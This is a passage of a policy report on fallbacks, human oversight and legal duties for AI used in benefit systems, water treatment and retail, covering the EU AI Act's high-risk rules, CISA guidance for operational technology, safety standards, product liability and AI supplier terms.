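An agency should also measure how long it takes to reverse a decision, as it would measure the time to repair a server. HMRC couldn't tell auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. Its overall complaint figures for Child Benefit showed no increase while the problem was growing, but calls to its helpline did rise. This suggests that an agency should watch every channel through which people report a problem, not only formal complaints.

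### What the safeguards cost

Every fallback uses public money that could otherwise go to claimants, but some safeguards cost little compared with the savings they put at risk. Suppose HMRC had given everyone in its first rollout a month's notice before suspending payment. If each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants had one child, the extra month would have cost about £1.1 million at the 2026–27 rate. That is less than 2 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved.

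Careless automation can also cost more than it saves. Robodebt was part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$971 million in spending on the scheme by government agencies and a debt settlement of A$1.2 billion. Much of that settlement presumably refunded or cancelled debts that the government had no right to claim, so it isn't a cost in the same sense.

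Safeguards may not always pay for themselves. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, which is tiny next to £60 million. New Zealand's ministry paid none, because the law doesn't authorise it. An agency that looks only at its own budget may find it cheaper to apologise for harm than to prevent it. The reason to pay for safeguards is that claimants suffer harm that doesn't appear in the agency's accounts.

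### Human error and essential private services

Human officials also make mistakes on a large scale. Errors by British officials caused £1.2 billion in benefit underpayments and £1 billion in overpayments in 2024–25, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Flawed official guidance also led the DWP to wrongly record about 26,000 carers as overpaid. The department expects to spend about two years reviewing 200,000 cases to find them.

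So a faulty rule can reach thousands of people without any automation, and an accurate AI system might well treat claimants better than an overworked office does. This is a good reason to compare an AI system with the service it would replace rather than with a perfect one, and to apply batch limits and bulk correction to new written guidance too. But services still need people with the authority to overrule a decision. New Zealand's staff noticed the missing energy payments during their ordinary work, and the failure came after they reported them. Human review is weak when staff only confirm what the computer proposes, and weaker still once they have lost the skill to decide a claim themselves.

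Another objection is that some private services are just as essential. A person whose bank freezes their only account can't pay rent either, and a household can't easily do without electricity or a phone. Pendleton and colleagues raise a related worry that a few very large cloud companies now hold much of the information and computing that daily life depends on.

The objection is right, and it shows that public ownership isn't the deciding factor. Four of the five premises can be true of a bank, and the fifth, a legal entitlement to the service, varies between countries and industries. A bank whose fraud model is unsure about a customer could let rent and grocery payments through up to a limit, block large transfers to new recipients and have a person review the case the same day. A city library whose AI recommends novels is a public service, but it needs almost none of this because a reader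 who dislikes a suggestion can pick another book.

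## What laws, standards and contracts require

A fallback costs money every year and may never run, so an operator may not pay for one unless someone can require it. The main EU law is the AI Act of 2024, which places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as "high-risk". The table shows roughly where the three examples stand in the EU if each is a new system built on a learned model.

| | Shopping assistant | Chlorine controller | Benefit system |
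|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk under the AI Act?** | No | Probably, if the government has designated the water company as a critical entity | Yes, if it judges whether people are entitled |
| **Main duties under the Act** | Customers must know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Human oversight, robustness, risk management and records | The same, plus an assessment of the effect on people's rights, and explanations for claimants |
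| **Start of high-risk duties** | Not applicable | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| **Compensation if the software is defective** | For injury and damage to private property | For injury and damage to private property | Rarely, because lost income alone doesn't count |
| **Advice and contracts** | The model supplier's terms | Guidance from security agencies, safety standards and the supplier's terms | The supplier's terms |

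### When a system counts as high-risk

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions for AI in infrastructure to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component. It must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The organisation using it must be a designated critical entity. The same chlorine controller could therefore be high-risk in a city but not in a small town whose water company is not designated, although a wrong dose would harm residents equally in both.

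The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as components whose failure endangers people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. So a manufacturer probably can't avoid the duties by marketing a chlorine controller as a way to save chemicals.

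An AI system with an independent shut-off might not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines from that category, partly because the existing safety systems keep working without it. A water company might similarly argue that its AI can't endanger anyone because a separate valve blocks dangerous water. If regulators agreed, the company would have a good reason to install the valve. But it would also escape the Act's duties to monitor and document the AI, even though the valve can fail.

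Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an AI that looks for anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that passes anomalies to an operator for checking is not. A tool that forecasts grid imbalances isn't high-risk either, because its link to harm is indirect, though the Commission accepts that a fault in it could affect grid stability. The Commission published these examples in May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. They aren't binding, but regulators will probably use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

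The test for benefit systems is broader. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, counts a system as high-risk even if it only recommends a decision to a caseworker or only flags claims as possible fraud. The Commission includes flagging because a flag can delay or suspend a payment before anyone has decided the claim. Lawmakers' reason, given in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Recital 58*, is that people need these benefits to take a full part in society, which is close to the argument for treating public services differently.

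Some supporting tools are exempt, such as one that translates a claim or summarises medical reports for a caseworker. The Commission exempts the summarising tool only if a caseworker reviews the relevant information. A language model might instead copy a claimant's income from a form so that ordinary software can calculate the payment. If nobody checks the copied number against the form, the exemption probably doesn't apply.

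The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt needs rules about automated decisions in general.

The Commission distinguishes between systems that judge emergency calls and systems that record them. It treats a system that warns staff of a life-threatening call in the queue as high-risk, even if a person decides what to do, but not a system that transcribes a panicked caller's words and picks out relevant keywords. In practice the difference in risk may be small, since a transcript that turns "can't breathe" into "can breathe" could also delay an ambulance.

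### Stopping safely and having a backup

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly and override its outputs. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

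The article doesn't specify the safe state for a robot, a chlorine controller or a benefit claim, although it is different for each. An agency could therefore have a working stop button and still leave claimants without money.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this resilience with redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article doesn't strictly require a backup. It also sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the SIL bands for physical safety functions. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which gives a buyer a figure to question.

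Providers of infrastructure and benefit systems generally assess their own compliance. This is cheaper than an outside inspection, but a provider that overlooked a type of flood when designing its controller will probably overlook it again when assessing the controller.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervision. There will still be little time for some of the preparation, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to publish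 guidance on monitoring systems after their release.

McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use on 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. A private water company that installs a controller in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, while one that installs the same controller in January 2028 would, which gives companies a reason to install systems before the deadline. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether regulators treat repeated retraining as a significant change in design.

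### Guidance for operational technology

The most specific advice for a system like the chlorine controller is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cyber-security agency, wrote it with eight other security agencies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves.

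The agencies want operators to set up failsafe mechanisms so that AI can "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". An operator should define performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It should also update its existing emergency procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. At the water works, this would mean written instructions for the night operator on which switch disconnects the AI and which dose to use next.

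The agencies say that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They also say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it can invent plausible but false information. They see predictive models as the usual choice near the equipment and language models as more suitable for business tasks, perhaps using data exported from the plant. The water company could reasonably use a language model to draft its maintenance report, but it shouldn't let the model decide when to close the valve.

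The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. But a person can't approve a new dose every minute, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. More practically, they suggest that AI that changes the control logic should bring in a person at particular points, such as when it crosses a safety threshold or another sensor's reading conflicts with it.

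The agencies recommend that staff practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, so that they keep their manual skills. They also recommend asking, before choosing AI, whether an established technology would do the job.

The guidance is voluntary by its own terms and imposes no requirements, but a court or regulator might later ask a water company why it ignored the guidance.

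### Safety standards for AI components

Safety engineers have long had standards for equipment like the shut-off valve, but they wrote most of them for software that doesn't learn. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. The standard relies on tracing each safety requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. If a neural network controls chlorine dosing, engineers have no line of code they can inspect to confirm that it will raise the dose in a flood.

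In 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on using AI in safety functions. It considers how much the safety function depends on the AI, and sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II.** Existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give adequate assurance.
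- **Class III.** Nobody can yet identify adequate methods.

A small model with a few adjustable numbers might be in Class I, while a large neural network that controls chlorine would be in Class II at best. The network's class matters less if a simple controller and an independent valve keep the water safe, because the safety function then depends much less on the AI. The Simplex design is based on this reasoning. TR 5469 only gives advice, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to set requirements.

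Carmakers have a more detailed document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. To follow it, they must derive requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, check that the data cover the conditions in which the car will drive, present the evidence as a safety case, and keep monitoring the AI after the car is sold. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later turn into a full standard or withdraw.

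Aviation's rules for AI are still emerging. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Machinery now has a similar arrangement, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. This lets specialists adapt the requirements to each industry, but they must write more documents before the details are known.

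Water companies have fewer standards to rely on. CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that international AI standards mostly suited ordinary information technology, and that AI might not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. A water company that wants proof that a machine-learning controller is safe will probably have to specify the tests itself.

### Liability for defective software

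The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. If an AI shopping assistant calls a cake nut-free and a customer has an allergic reaction, the customer could claim compensation from the company that made the assistant without proving that anyone was careless. If the underlying model was defective, the customer could also claim against the model's supplier.

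The customer still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. This is hard with a system that may give a different answer the next day, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the claim is likely to be right. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't remove the company's liability.

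It is less clear whether one wrong sentence makes an assistant a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An injured shopper would reply that an assistant is software that produces new advice for each customer. The distinction seems fair, and the revised directive's treatment of software helps the shopper's argument, but courts will have to decide.

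The directive also doesn't cover much of the harm in the other examples. A resident made ill by a defective chlorine controller could claim compensation, but a brewery that lost a batch of beer couldn't, because the directive excludes property used only for business. Someone who wrongly loses benefits couldn't claim for that alone, because the loss is purely financial. A fast appeal would help most people harmed by a benefit system more than product liability would.

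### What AI suppliers promise

Suppliers' contracts deal separately with a model's availability, the accuracy of its answers and its permitted uses. Consumer subscriptions generally come with no uptime guarantee, but business customers can often get one. Microsoft, for example, has promised 99.9 per cent availability for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service.

When a supplier breaks an uptime promise, the usual remedy is a credit on the customer's bill. A water company that pays £3,000 a month and gets a 10 per cent credit after a long outage receives £300. Giving bottled water to 50,000 residents at £2 each would cost it £100,000 a day. The credit may encourage the supplier to improve its service, but the company still needs a fallback. An uptime promise also doesn't cover silent failures.

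Suppliers generally disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of answers. OpenAI's standard consumer terms have limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Such limits indicate how little risk the supplier intends to accept for a customer who pays $20 a month, but they don't override the EU's product liability rules or other legally protected rights.

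Some suppliers' terms also restrict dangerous uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and essential government services. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required review by a qualified professional in areas such as healthcare and insurance, but only where the output reached consumers, so it would not cover a water company using a model internally. Suppliers also can't enforce these rules reliably, because they may not know what customers do with their models.

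### A consumer model in an essential service

Suppose an engineer at a small water company pastes the day's readings into a chatbot, using an ordinary subscription, and asks for a chlorine dose. The answers are good, so a colleague writes a program that sends the chatbot new readings every few minutes and passes its replies to the pump. The waterworks now depends on AI to control its chlorine dosing, although nobody bought an AI controller.

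The supplier's terms may forbid this use, but that protects the supplier more than the town. If the use is high-risk under the AI Act, the company that turned a general chatbot into a controller can become the system's legal provider. It would then take on a provider's duties, including documenting and testing a model it didn't build.

Under EU law, when a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share technical documents, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. One sentence in the provider's terms can therefore leave a customer, such as a water company, responsible for a high-risk system without the information it needs to meet its legal duties.

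Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. This helps a company that negotiates before it builds. If the supplier refuses, the company should choose another model. The engineer with the subscription never negotiated anything. If her company isn't a designated critical entity, the high-risk duties don't apply to anyone in her case.

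Operators can address some of the risks of AI in their contracts with vendors. CISA and its partners suggest that operators require vendors to disclose any AI in their equipment, to warn operators if they discover that it can give improper advice, and to let operators switch AI features off. Operators should also ask whether the equipment can run without a constant internet connection. A water company should also require notice of model changes, so that it can repeat its tests before a new version sets any chemical doses. Small companies have little bargaining power with an AI supplier, but several could negotiate together.

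### The case for and against binding rules

The best argument for binding rules is that operators don't bear all the costs of failure. Suppose a backup for the chlorine controller costs £40,000 a year and removes a 2 per cent annual chance of an accident that would cost the company £500,000 and residents £5 million. On average, the backup saves the company £10,000 a year and residents £100,000. The combined saving is well above the cost, but a company that considers only its own budget won't buy the backup.

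Liability could correct this by making the company pay for residents' losses. But people who get a stomach illness from tap water rarely know that the water caused it. If successful claims recovered only a tenth of residents' losses, the backup would save the company £20,000 a year, only half its cost.

Pendleton and colleagues want resilience measures for AI now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They compare AI to American utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is good evidence that protection is hard to add later, but weaker evidence for any particular rule, because a rule written in 1995 might have required the wrong protection.

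People who oppose binding rules mainly worry that a strict requirement could produce paperwork instead of safety, since engineers haven't agreed on how to show that a learned controller is safe. This objection has some force, because EU lawmakers had to postpone their own deadline partly because the standards weren't ready.

Rules can also delay systems that are better than the ones they replace. If 1,000 waterworks each make a dangerous error once every ten years, and AI would halve that rate, a two-year delay in adopting it would lead to 100 extra errors. The delay causes this harm only if the AI is better, and an operator would need good evidence before claiming that it is.

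Another objection is that the law should regulate the water rather than the software. American rules already prohibit water from rivers and lakes from entering the pipes with less than 0.2 milligrams of disinfectant per litre for more than four hours, whether a neural network or a person sets the dose. Such limits are valuable because they don't depend on a definition of AI. But a company can meet them for years while its staff forget how to run the plant by hand, and the regulator learns this only when the AI fails.

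These objections are much stronger against detailed rules for AI than against a rule that the service must be able to continue without it. A regulator could require every water company to run its plant for two days a year with the AI switched off, while meeting the ordinary drinking water limits. This wouldn't need a new AI standard or a decision about what counts as a safety component, and it would also cover the engineer's improvised controller. A benefit agency could similarly be required to show that it can pay existing claimants for a month without its decision system.

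Such a rule would cost money, mainly for staff, and it wouldn't help detect silent failures while the AI was running. A drill in calm weather wouldn't prove that the operators could cope with a flood, so the regulator would have to vary the conditions or add a simulator. The rule would be pointless for the shopping assistant, because the shop loses sales if its search box doesn't work and so already has good reason to maintain it.
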